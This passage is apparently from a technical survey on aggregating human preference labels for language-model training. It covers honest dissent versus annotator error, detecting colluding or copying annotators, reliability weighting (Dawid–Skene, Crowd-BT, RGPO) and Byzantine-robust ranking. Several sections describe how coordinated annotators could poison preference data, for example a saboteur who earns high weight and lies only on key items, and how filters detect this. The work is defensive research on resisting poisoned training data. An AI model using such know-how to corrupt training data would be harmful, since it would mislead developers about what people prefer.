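Muhumuza and colleagues have a better argument against carelessness. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels for a boundary post, 58.2 percent had highlights that overlapped by at least half, so they had probably read the post properly. But the same person can read the same words and choose a different label on another day. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into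 segments and labelled each segment's function, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but often changed the labels. This is a single reader and a very different task, but it shows why overlapping highlights cannot rule out that annotators were wavering between labels.

Unstable labels are also concentrated on value-laden questions, because people often have no settled view on them. An attacker can limit their interference to political questions, where dissent looks normal.

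### Does it follow a known group?

Dissent that follows region, religion or first language is hard to explain as carelessness. In PluriHarms, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. An even split can also hide a group pattern. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that divided 49 to 48 percent between keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73 percent favoured the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

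*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered each group's true answers better than standard aggregation. But it can preserve only differences between the recorded categories, and the 35 people in the running example might share a taste but no demographic trait.

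A group of annotators can label differently from the rest without holding different values. Its members may have read a poor translation of the instructions, or an attacker may have recruited them all in one place. The pattern may also be due to chance. A developer who tests twenty unrelated traits at the usual 5 percent significance level has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent link.

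### Are there signs of copying or coordination?

Most methods for estimating reliability assume that, given the correct answer, annotators make mistakes independently. Collusion breaks this assumption and changes the correlations between annotators' answers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses these correlations to split annotators into two groups. The method needs either one trusted annotator or an honest majority to decide which group is adversarial. An honest minority with shared values would also produce correlated answers, so such a split is not by itself evidence of an attack.

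Stronger evidence comes from questions where shared values give no reason to agree. Suppose annotators compare 20 pairs of answers that differ only trivially. Two people choosing independently will match on about ten. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs of people, and about one of these will match on 18 or more questions by chance. If a whole group matches that closely, its members are probably copying each other or following a script. The developer should shuffle the order of the answers separately for each person, so that a shared habit of clicking on the left doesn't look like copying. Many people also mildly prefer longer answers, which can raise agreement too.

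Careful attackers can escape such tests by coordinating only on the few questions they care about. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) tested three detection algorithms on data from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One caught nearly every attempt to suppress rivals' papers once a group had about 20 members, and another needed groups of about 50. The third needed at least 80 and missed subtler kinds of collusion even in the largest groups tested. Used together, the algorithms detected collusion in smaller groups.

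Annotators may also be copying from a language model. Shvets suggests that overly stable labels on repeated items are a warning sign, because the human reader's labels shifted between sessions in a way the models' labels did not.

### Lost opinions or unstable answers?

Researchers disagree about what developers would find if they ran these tests widely. Munir and colleagues argue that statistical methods wrongly classify pluralism as error and that majority votes erase it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is right, removing disagreement mostly discards real opinions.

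Chua and colleagues add that forcing people to choose can create disagreement where there is none. They gave 20 Malaysians prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three people judged each prompt's three responses separately as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most of the raters accepted. But this count alone is weak evidence of coherent local perspectives, so the case for them rests on the reasons participants wrote down. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, close to the actual 79 percent.

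Ghafouri and colleagues argue instead that researchers should establish whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. In support, Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They noticed only 9 percent of these swaps, and many justified the swapped response. This shows that people monitor their choices poorly, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose differently if asked again. Some participants missed the swap and still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

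The two camps disagree less than they appear to, since Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement is real and want to keep it. VariErr provides the best evidence here on how much variation comes from mistakes and how much from real disagreement, because its annotators judged their own earlier answers. Removing labels that none of the annotators who gave them still defended reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes were common, but most of the variation remained. These proportions may not apply to preference labels, however, because the task was about logic rather than values and the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement.

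### Why three annotators per question cannot settle it

Many of these datasets have three labels per question. When the labels split two to one, there is no second dissenter to compare with the first, and the split does not show whether the dissenter would give the same answer if asked again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators they cannot separate different thresholds from noise.

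Collecting three labels each on thousands more questions does not help separate mistakes from honest disagreement if the labels are anonymous. Suppose every HateXplain post had one correct label, and each annotator independently missed it 20 percent of the time, choosing either wrong label equally often. Annotators would then disagree on 48.6 percent of posts, close to the actual 48.7 percent in the training set. Different views could produce the same rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether the disagreement is error.

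With the same budget of 300 labels, a developer can learn more by having ten annotators answer the same 15 questions twice, some weeks apart, than by having three annotators answer each of 100 questions. The repeated design gives 150 comparisons between an annotator's earlier and later answers and, on each question, 45 pairs of annotators to compare. Using the calculation described earlier, the developer can work out how much of the disagreement persists, and then ask whether that part comes from values, a misreading or an attack.

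## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

When comparisons have right answers, annotators who are wrong more often should get less weight. Statisticians have worked out how to set these weights and how to estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing the right answers. But the same calculation wrongly gives less weight to annotators who look inaccurate only because they have different preferences.

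### How much each vote should count

Suppose the developer already knows how accurate everyone is. Every comparison has one correct answer, annotator i gives it with probability pᵢ whatever the comparison, and annotators make their errors independently. Researchers call this the one-coin model, because one biased coin describes each annotator. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which annotator i has weight

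wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

Bonald and Combes (2016) prove in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that this rule is optimal, even when annotators skip some items. An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time has weight ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time has weight ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so one 90 percent annotator outvotes five 60 percent annotators. If two 60 percent annotators choose the first answer and one 90 percent annotator chooses the second, the odds for the first are 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25. The second answer therefore has an 80 percent chance of being right, even though it received fewer votes.

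An annotator who guesses at random has weight zero, and one who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the rule counts their vote for the other side. In this model, someone who deliberately gives the wrong answer every time is as useful as an expert who is always right. Gao and Zhou (2013) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that annotators who are usually wrong are still informative, provided the analyst can detect them and invert their answers.

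### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The pattern of agreement between annotators reveals their accuracy. Rescale accuracy to a reliability θᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which runs from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons on which annotators i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, Cᵢⱼ = θᵢθⱼ. Three annotators give three such products, which are enough to solve for each reliability:

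θ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃.

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and 2 and 3 on 56 percent. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so θ₁² = 0.64 and annotator 1 is right 90 percent of the time.

Reversing the sign of every θ leaves all the products unchanged, so agreement alone cannot distinguish a reliable pool from one in which everyone is usually wrong. Bonald and Combes therefore assume that average reliability is positive. They also need at least three annotators who do better or worse than chance, because two annotators give only one product from which to estimate two unknowns.

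Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for clinicians who judge the same patients. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to give each label for each true answer. It can represent a doctor who rarely misses an illness but often diagnoses one in healthy patients, which a single accuracy figure cannot. The analyst fits it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators. In the one-coin version with two possible answers, it works as follows:

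1. Start with a guess at the probability that each answer is correct, such as its share of the votes.
2. Maximisation step: set each annotator's accuracy to the average probability, under the current guess, that their labels are correct.
3. Expectation step: turn the accuracies into log-odds weights, add up the weighted votes on each comparison, and convert the total back into a probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

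With full confusion matrices, step 2 estimates every entry of the table as a weighted proportion. Each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum that is far from the best fit.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, solve this problem by giving EM a better starting point. They split the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each. A tensor decomposition recovers each group's average confusion matrix from the correlations among the three averages. They then estimate each annotator's own matrix by comparing that annotator's labels with another group's average. If these estimates are accurate enough, one round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. This takes the fewest annotators possible, up to logarithmic factors. Well below that number, every method mislabels a constant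 share of the items. If three annotators label each item and each is right 60 percent of the time, for example, the best rule is a majority vote, which is wrong 35 percent of the time.

### When weighting beats a majority vote

The proofs that weighting helps assume that every comparison has a correct answer, that errors are independent given that answer, that each annotator's accuracy is the same across comparisons, and that annotators are better than chance on average. They also require enough annotators and comparisons.

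Even then, weighting gains nothing if everyone is equally accurate, because the weights are all the same. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) calculate the gain in other cases in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*. With m annotators per item, the lowest achievable error rate is roughly e^(−mI), where I is the average of −log(2√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))) and pᵢ is the accuracy of annotator i. With majority voting, the error rate falls more slowly as m grows, unless all the accuracies are equal. If half the annotators are right 90 percent of the time and half 60 percent, their formulas imply that a 1 percent error rate requires about 17 annotators per item with the best weights and about 27 with a majority vote.

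The gap is much larger when a few experts work among many spammers who answer at random. Shah and Yu (2018), in *Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically*, summarise how many labels each method needs per item. The number is proportional to 1/(average of θ²) for the best method and to 1/(average of θ)² for a majority vote. If one annotator in ten is always right and the rest answer at random, these expressions equal 10 and 100.

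Gao and Zhou show that majority voting can fail completely in such a pool. The experts shift the vote by the number of experts, while the spammers' random votes shift it by about the square root of the number of spammers. With 100 perfect experts among 10,000 annotators, the majority is wrong on 16 percent of items, and with ten it is wrong on 46 percent, little better than guessing. With 100 experts, their bound on the error rate of Dawid–Skene is e^(−50).

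That bound requires every annotator to label every item, and the number of items must be at least the square of the number of annotators times a logarithmic factor. This comes to about 117,000 items for a hundred annotators and over two billion for 10,000. Their procedure for starting EM also fails if each possible label is the correct one equally often, which is usually the case with preference labels because developers shuffle the order of the two answers. The method of Zhang and colleagues does not have this restriction.

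These conditions are sufficient, and EM often works with far less data, but some of the data requirement is unavoidable. Bonald and Combes prove that, for any method, the number of items needed to estimate every reliability to within ε grows in the worst case as 1/(α²a⁴ε²). Here α is the share of items each annotator labels, and a is the reliability of the best pair of colleagues for checking the hardest-to-check annotator. Halving α quadruples the requirement, because any two annotators both label only a share α² of the items. If those colleagues are right 60 percent of the time instead of 90, a falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the requirement rises at least 256-fold.

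Weighting can also do worse than a majority vote if annotators' accuracy depends on the item. Gao and Zhou analyse a pool in which half the annotators are right 80 percent of the time on common items but guess at random on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. In a dataset of 10,000 items, 100 are rare. Dawid–Skene estimates reliability mainly from the common items, so the annotators who seem reliable there also get most of the weight on the rare ones. Gao and Zhou prove that, for large enough datasets, it makes at least one error for every eight rare items with probability at least 0.3, whereas the majority vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of annotators. The same problem would arise in a preference dataset with a few prompts in a language that only some annotators read well.

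Shah and Yu propose a method for pools of specialists. They have every annotator answer a shared set of questions, then cluster those who often agree. If there are d types of item and d types of annotator, and annotators guess at random outside their specialty, the number of labels needed per item grows in proportion to d (ignoring logarithmic factors), compared with d² for majority vote. The method still assumes that each item has one right answer.

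### From right answers to rankings

Dawid–Skene treats each comparison as a separate question, so it doesn't use the fact that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. It also needs several labels on the same comparison, since a single label doesn't show whether the annotator was right.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, address this with a model, known as Crowd-BT, that estimates a ranking and each annotator's quality together. It adds a quality ηₖ for annotator k to the Bradley–Terry model:

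P(k prefers x to y) = ηₖσ(r(x) − r(y)) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(r(y) − r(x)).

In Crowd-BT, an annotator with quality 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with quality ½ chooses at random, and one with quality 0 follows the model with the preferences reversed. Crowd-BT penalises an annotator less for an unusual vote when the two items have similar scores, because the vote is then harder to predict. For example, an annotator with quality 0.9 picks the higher-scored item 54 percent of the time when the score gap is 0.2 and 86 percent of the time when it is 3.

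Because items recur across comparisons, Crowd-BT can estimate quality even if each pair has only one label. This suits leaderboards, where the same models are compared many times. It is less useful for raw RLHF data, where each prompt has its own small set of answers, unless a reward model links the scores across prompts. The sign problem remains, because replacing every η with 1 − η and flipping the sign of every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

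### What happens to the 35

Suppose the annotators in the running example divide the same way on many prompts, so that the estimates are stable. EM starts from the majority vote. The 65 match it on every pair, which would give them infinite weight, so we cap their accuracy at 0.99 and their weight at 4.60. (Gao and Zhou use a similar cap, because EM can never change an estimate that reaches 0 or 1.) The 35 match it on one pair in three, B over C, so their estimated accuracy is one third and their weight is log(1/2), about −0.69.

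The method then counts the minority's votes in reverse. On A against B, their 35 votes for B count for A, and the log-odds for A are 65 × 4.60 + 35 × 0.69, about 323. Everyone prefers B to C, but the minority's votes for B count against it, so the log-odds for B are only 65 × 4.60 − 35 × 0.69, about 274. The method therefore assigns lower confidence to the pair on which everyone agrees than to the pairs on which people differ.

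Crowd-BT distorts the unanimous pair further. With unconstrained scores for the three answers, the likelihood is highest when the minority has quality 0, A scores far above B and C, and σ(r(B) − r(C)) is only 0.65. The model scores B and C fairly close together because it counts the minority's 35 votes for B as votes for C.

Two of the method's assumptions fail whatever the minority's motives. Accuracy is not constant across pairs, because the 35 always match the majority's answer on one pair and never on the other two. Their disagreements with the majority are not independent either, because the same 35 people dissent together. If the 35 are honest, a more basic assumption also fails, because the comparison between A and B has no single right answer. The method picks A whether or not they are honest.

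The agreement formula can expose the problem because, if the model were right, checking an annotator against any two colleagues would give the same estimate of that annotator's reliability. Members of the same camp always agree, so C = 1, and members of opposite camps agree on one comparison in three, so C = −1/3. Checking a minority member against two majority members gives θ² = 1/9, or a reliability of magnitude 1/3. Checking the same person against two fellow dissenters gives θ² = 1. The developer can tell from such a large mismatch that a single accuracy figure cannot describe these annotators.

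Full confusion matrices do not help much, because in preference data their true answers are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". They can therefore represent an annotator who favours whichever response comes first, but not one who prefers A to B regardless of order.

Most real minorities agree with the majority more often than this one does, so weighting reduces their influence without reversing their votes. Suppose the 35 match the estimated answers on 70 percent of comparisons and the 65 match them on 95 percent. Their weights are 0.85 and 2.94, so the minority's share of the total weight falls from 35 percent to about 13 percent, even on comparisons where its members have a considered view. A saboteur can exploit this weighting by answering honestly on most questions to earn a high weight and lying only on the few that matter.

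### Tests with known answers

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The table gives the percentage of items each method labelled wrongly.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, started from majority vote | Dawid–Skene, spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
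| Document quality | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
| Dog breeds | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Relevance of search results | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on all five datasets. The spectral start made little difference, so the simpler start seems good enough in practice, though it lacks the spectral start's guarantee. But estimating reliability does not always help. On the sentence task, two other methods that also use agreement across items had error rates of 39.75 and 49.13 percent, far worse than a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real data violate those methods' idealised assumptions.

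Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 annotators labeling 1,500 items with two possible answers. Five were experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72), and two were adversaries (0.35 to 0.50). With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2 percent of the true labels, compared with 81.2 percent for majority vote. With seven labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 97.0 percent and majority vote 91.0 percent.

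When Beskorovainyi replaced the adversaries with mediocre annotators, Dawid–Skene scored 88.7 percent at three labels per item and the majority vote scored 85.4 percent. So the adversaries had lowered the majority vote's score by about four points and Dawid–Skene's by only half a point. At three labels per item, a classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels also had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than one trained on majority labels, 0.973 compared with 0.956.

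The form of the weights matters as well. Beskorovainyi also tried a simpler rule, already in commercial use, that adds 0.1 to an annotator's weight after each agreement with the consensus and subtracts 0.1 after each disagreement, up to a maximum of 2. With three labels per item, this rule did no better than a majority vote. Experts and mediocre annotators both drifted to the maximum, and the adversaries ended with a median weight of 1.9.

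This simulation suits Dawid–Skene unusually well. Every item has a true answer, and the adversaries err independently at rates not far from chance. Even with three labels per item, each annotator labels about 375 items on average. The results support giving less weight to careless or contrary individuals, but they don't show whether this works against a group that shares a view or a plan.

### Reliability weights in preference training

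In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid–Skene to language-model training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has a latent true preference, which may be a tie. EM estimates this preference along with a confusion matrix for each annotator. The developer drops the comparisons estimated to be ties and trains on the rest.

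RGPO also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. It computes the reliability-weighted share of votes for each response and the entropy H of that split, which is 0 for unanimity and 1 for an even split. It then multiplies the training loss by ½(1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)), where λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.50 for an even split, so a contested comparison that passes the tie filter has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

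Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains a policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two datasets and measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. RGPO raised the win rate in 32 of 36 comparisons with the same method without RGPO. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Adding RGPO to DPO on the MultiPref dataset raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7 to 46.6 percent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

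RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model worse. Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard was 36.9 percent before any preference training and fell to 6.1 percent after SimPO training on HelpSteer2. With RGPO it was 26.1 percent, which is still worse than not training on those labels at all.

Much of the effect may come from discarding contested comparisons. RGPO classed 29 percent of MultiPref comparisons and 32 percent of HelpSteer2 comparisons as ties, compared with 12 percent of each when every annotator counted equally. Dropping the comparisons annotators felt least confident about helped DPO less than using RGPO did, which suggests that the reliability estimates add something. A stricter control would drop the same number of comparisons, chosen by the raw vote split.

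In MultiPref, most of the annotators with very low reliability scores had labelled only a few items, so their scores reflect a lack of data more than poor judgment. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. They found consistent differences between positions, but one position may combine many people's labels, and the differences could come from how the dataset orders the labels.

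Huang and colleagues describe the latent preference as a statistical summary, not necessarily the one objectively correct answer. But the equations are the same under either interpretation, so a sincere dissenter still counts as an inaccurate annotator. The benchmarks report only an overall win rate, so they would not show any resulting harm to a minority.

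## Ranking when a minority may answer arbitrarily

Reliability weights suit annotators who err independently and whose accuracy stays the same across questions. Annotators who plan an attack together violate both assumptions, so statisticians have looked for ranking methods that still work against them, first when the attackers follow a simple rule and then when they may answer arbitrarily.

### Annotators who vote the opposite way

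Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, study the mildest case. A share η of the labels comes from faithful annotators, who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The rest comes from annotators who follow the same model with the preferences reversed, like those with quality 0 in Crowd-BT. If faithful annotators prefer x to y with probability p, the expected share of labels for x is

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) = ½ + (2η − 1)(p − ½).

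The opposite voters pull the expected vote shares in every pair towards one half by the same factor. As long as they are a minority, they never reverse the expected result for a pair, so collecting more labels helps. The number of labels needed to find the top K items grows as 1/(2η − 1)², where η is the fraction of labels from faithful voters, and Suh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Compared with a fully faithful pool, the developer needs about 3 times as many labels if 20 percent come from opposite voters, 11 times as many at 35 percent and 100 times as many at 45 percent. If 35 percent of labels are random instead, the developer needs only 2.4 times as many.

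A developer who knows η can undo the distortion by subtracting 1 − η from each observed share and dividing by 2η − 1. If η is unknown, the method of Suh and colleagues estimates it first. The number of labels their proof requires grows as 1/(2η − 1)⁴, a factor of about 120 when the minority is 35 percent, and they leave open whether another method could need fewer. But if every pair comes up equally often and the developer only wants an order, counting wins is enough, because the distortion shrinks every share toward one half by the same factor and so doesn't change the order of the Borda scores.

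The correction can also show that the model doesn't fit the data. In the running example, everyone prefers B to C. With η = 0.65, the corrected probability that a faithful annotator prefers B to C is (1 − 0.35)/0.3, or about 2.17, which is impossible. The model assumes the 35 always vote the opposite way, but they agree with the majority on this pair. Most real minorities agree with the majority on something, so the model rarely describes them.

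### Comparisons corrupted one by one

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) allows a stronger attack. The labels initially follow the Bradley–Terry model, but an adversary who knows the true scores and has seen all the labels then changes, deletes or inserts some of them. The corruption can take any form but affects only some of the comparisons.

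This is a reasonable model of someone who tampers with a stored dataset. It is less suitable for dishonest annotators, because each of them contaminates every pair they label. If 5 percent of annotators are dishonest and ten randomly chosen people label each pair, about 40 percent of pairs will have at least one dishonest label. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) formalize this comparison in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*. They count a pair as corrupted if any bad voter has judged it, and find that the method of Agarwal and colleagues can tolerate only a share of bad voters that shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

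### How arbitrary voters defeat Rank Centrality

Datar and colleagues assume nothing about the bad voters, whom they call Byzantine, a computer-science term for participants who may behave arbitrarily. These voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and they can coordinate. The honest voters all follow a single Bradley–Terry model. The developer must decide which voters compare which pairs before seeing any votes.

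Datar and colleagues start from Rank Centrality, a popular algorithm by Negahban, Oh and Shah that scores items using a random walk among them. At each step, the walker picks a rival of the current item at random and moves there with probability equal to the share of voters who prefer that rival. An item's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there, which is higher for items that win more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these fractions are proportional to w = e^r, where r is the item's score in the earlier notation. This is because the flow from x to y, w(x) × w(y)/(w(x) + w(y)), equals the flow from y to x.

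In the running example, the walker spends 48 percent of the time at A, 42 percent at B and 10 percent at C. Rank Centrality therefore puts A first, whereas fitting the Bradley–Terry model with its usual loss puts B first. The two methods would agree if the data followed the model. B overtakes A under Rank Centrality once the minority exceeds about 38 percent, compared with one third under Borda.

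In the attack that Datar and colleagues analyse, every bad voter always votes for the worse item. This is more damaging than the reversed preferences in the model of Suh and colleagues, where opposite voters are as uncertain about close pairs as everyone else. Suppose honest voters prefer the better of two similar items 52 percent of the time. If 10 percent of voters have reversed preferences, the better item still wins with 51.6 percent of the vote. If those voters always vote for the worse item instead, the better item gets 46.8 percent and loses.

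Adding more voters does not correct for the attack, because the attack changes the expected shares. Datar and colleagues prove that, for some sets of true scores, the relative error in Rank Centrality's output is at least a constant times the share of bad voters, however large the dataset. With only honest voters, the error would shrink towards zero as the dataset grew. However, the constant in the proof is at most about 0.004, so when 30 percent of voters are bad, the theorem guarantees a relative error of only about 0.1 percent.

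Their simulation is better evidence that the attack matters in practice. It used 200 items and 100 voters for each compared pair. When about 30 percent of voters always chose the worse item, the correlation between Rank Centrality's ranking and the true one was close to zero.

### Filtering voters against the median

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious votes before running Rank Centrality. It works as follows:

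1. Take one item x and its d rivals. Choose k voters at random and have each of them compare x with all d rivals, recording 1 for a vote for x and 0 for a vote against.
2. Give each rival a plus or minus sign, and add up each voter's answers with those signs.
3. Find the median of the k sums. Mark every voter whose sum is more than 5δ from the median, where δ is about √(½ d ln k).
4. If more than about 8(d + 1) voters are marked, drop those voters' answers about x.
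5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every possible pattern of signs, and the whole procedure for every item. Then run Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

Adding votes with plus and minus signs reveals attackers who balance their votes to keep a normal total. Suppose x is as good as each of 100 rivals, and a vote for x counts as 1 and a vote against x as 0. Honest voters then choose x about 50 times. An attacker who votes for x against the first 50 rivals and against x on the other 50 also has a total of 50. But with plus signs on the first 50 votes and minus signs on the rest, the attacker's sum is still 50, while honest voters' sums average 0 with a standard deviation of 5. For any large set of deviations, there is a pattern of signs that exposes it.

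The median is a safe reference point because honest voters are the majority and their sums cluster together. An average would be unsafe because attackers could pull it towards their own sums. The limit in step 4 allows for honest voters whose sums fall far from the median by chance.

The filter acts only on votes that could noticeably distort the scores, so it keeps votes from attackers who happen to do no harm. Datar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a bad voter's other answers may still be useful.

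Suppose K is the total number of voters and at most K(1 − ε)/2 of them are bad. Each pair needs at least 18d/ε² voters, where d is the largest number of rivals any item has, and the number of rivals must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of items. The relative error in the scores is then, with high probability, at most

480 b^(5/2) × max(d/k, √(ln k / d′)),

where b is the ratio of the largest true score w to the smallest, and d′ is the smallest number of rivals any item has. The first term comes from the outliers that step 4 tolerates, and the second from bad voters who stay just inside the threshold.

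Both terms can shrink as the dataset grows, which Rank Centrality alone cannot achieve under attack. But a useful bound requires far more voters and rivals than any real project has. If 35 percent of voters are bad, ε is 0.3 and each pair needs 200 voters per rival, or 10,000 voters when each item has 50 rivals. Even if all the items are equally good, so that b is 1, each item needs several million rivals before the bound on the error falls below 100 percent.

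Checking all 2^d patterns of signs is also too slow. A faster version splits each item's rivals into small groups and checks each group separately. With the thresholds used in the proof, no voter can be far enough from the median to be removed unless there are more than about 10²¹ items, so with fewer items the algorithm is identical to Rank Centrality.

Datar and colleagues used much tighter thresholds in their experiments. The most effective attack on the resulting filter had all the bad voters submit the same random ranking, and even then the filter roughly halved Rank Centrality's error. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, with simulated attackers added, the slower version beat Rank Centrality for most attacks and most shares of attackers. The order itself improved only slightly, partly because five of the kinds had similar scores. These results are encouraging, but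 they cover only a handful of attacks, and the guarantee against every attack does not apply to the modified thresholds.

Applying the filter to preference labels raises two further problems. First, each voter must compare one item with many others, which suits a leaderboard with a few hundred models better than prompts with four answers each. Second, the filter assumes that all honest voters share the same scores. If the camps in the running example divided the same way over a large set of items, a working filter would drop the 35 even if they were sincere.

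### Why half is the limit

Datar and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can rank reliably once half the voters are bad. Suppose half the voters follow one set of scores, w, and the other half follow a very different set, w′. The votes have the same distribution whichever half is honest, so no algorithm can determine from them which set of scores is correct.

Now suppose an algorithm gets close to the truth with probability above one half in each world. The two probabilities add up to more than one, so some output must be close to both w and w′. That is impossible, because we chose them to be far apart. The developer can therefore do no better than toss a coin to pick a camp. As in the earlier argument about imitators, we assume that the developer has only the votes.

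Even a minority of bad voters can be too large in practice, because the number of voters required per pair rises steeply as the share of bad voters approaches half. At 49 percent, the condition requires 45,000 voters per pair for each rival.

A similar limit applies to estimating annotators' accuracy on questions with right answers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm that works even if almost half the workers collude perfectly and choose which questions to get wrong. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) points out that this guarantee requires most workers to answer most of the questions, and gives a method that needs much less overlap between the questions workers answer.

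Ma and Olshevsky start from the earlier agreement formula, Cᵢⱼ = θᵢθⱼ, which still holds between honest annotators, so each other annotator j provides an estimate of annotator i's reliability, Cᵢⱼ/θⱼ. A dishonest annotator can make this estimate arbitrarily high or low. The algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates for each annotator, averages the rest, and repeats until the reliabilities converge. It then uses them to weight the votes.

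Ma and Olshevsky prove exactly when this method recovers the honest annotators' reliabilities, given exact agreement rates. The network linking annotators who share questions must not split into weakly connected parts. If 100 annotators all share questions with one another, the condition allows at most 24 dishonest annotators. The method therefore gives more freedom in assigning questions but tolerates fewer attackers, and its guarantee would not cover the 35 in the running example. When they added corrupted workers to real datasets, the method beat twelve others.

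### Recovering a reliable minority

Some outside information can make ranking possible even when half or more of the workers answer arbitrarily, as the manager's ratings do in the method of Steinhardt and colleagues. The method first has to find the groups of workers that the manager then chooses between.

The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, where a 1 means the item is among that worker's favourites. The reliable workers' rows are roughly the same, so a large part of the table repeats a single pattern. The algorithm therefore looks for entries that fit the observed ratings while penalising tables with many unrelated patterns. It also limits how many favourites each row can have. Otherwise a spammer who gave half the items top marks would have more influence than an honest worker who gave top marks to a tenth of them.

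The manager then rates a random sample of items. The algorithm finds the rows whose top items score best on those ratings, taking as many rows as there are reliable workers. It then averages these rows and converts the average into a single set of items.

Reliable workers can use the scale differently from the manager, and some can be harsher than others. But when the manager thinks one item is clearly better than another, they must on average rate it higher too. The weaker this tendency, the weaker the guarantee. If the manager's ratings are yes or no and reliable workers match them 60 percent of the time, the average quality of the chosen items may fall short of the best by 6ε instead of ε.

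The manager's workload is modest, but each worker must supply on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, ignoring logarithms, where α is the share of reliable workers and β the share of items the manager wants to keep. For the top tenth, ε = 0.1 and 35 percent reliable workers, this is about 2.3 million times a constant. The point of the theorem is that this figure does not grow with the number of items if the number of workers grows with it. But the figure exceeds the total number of items in most preference datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary.

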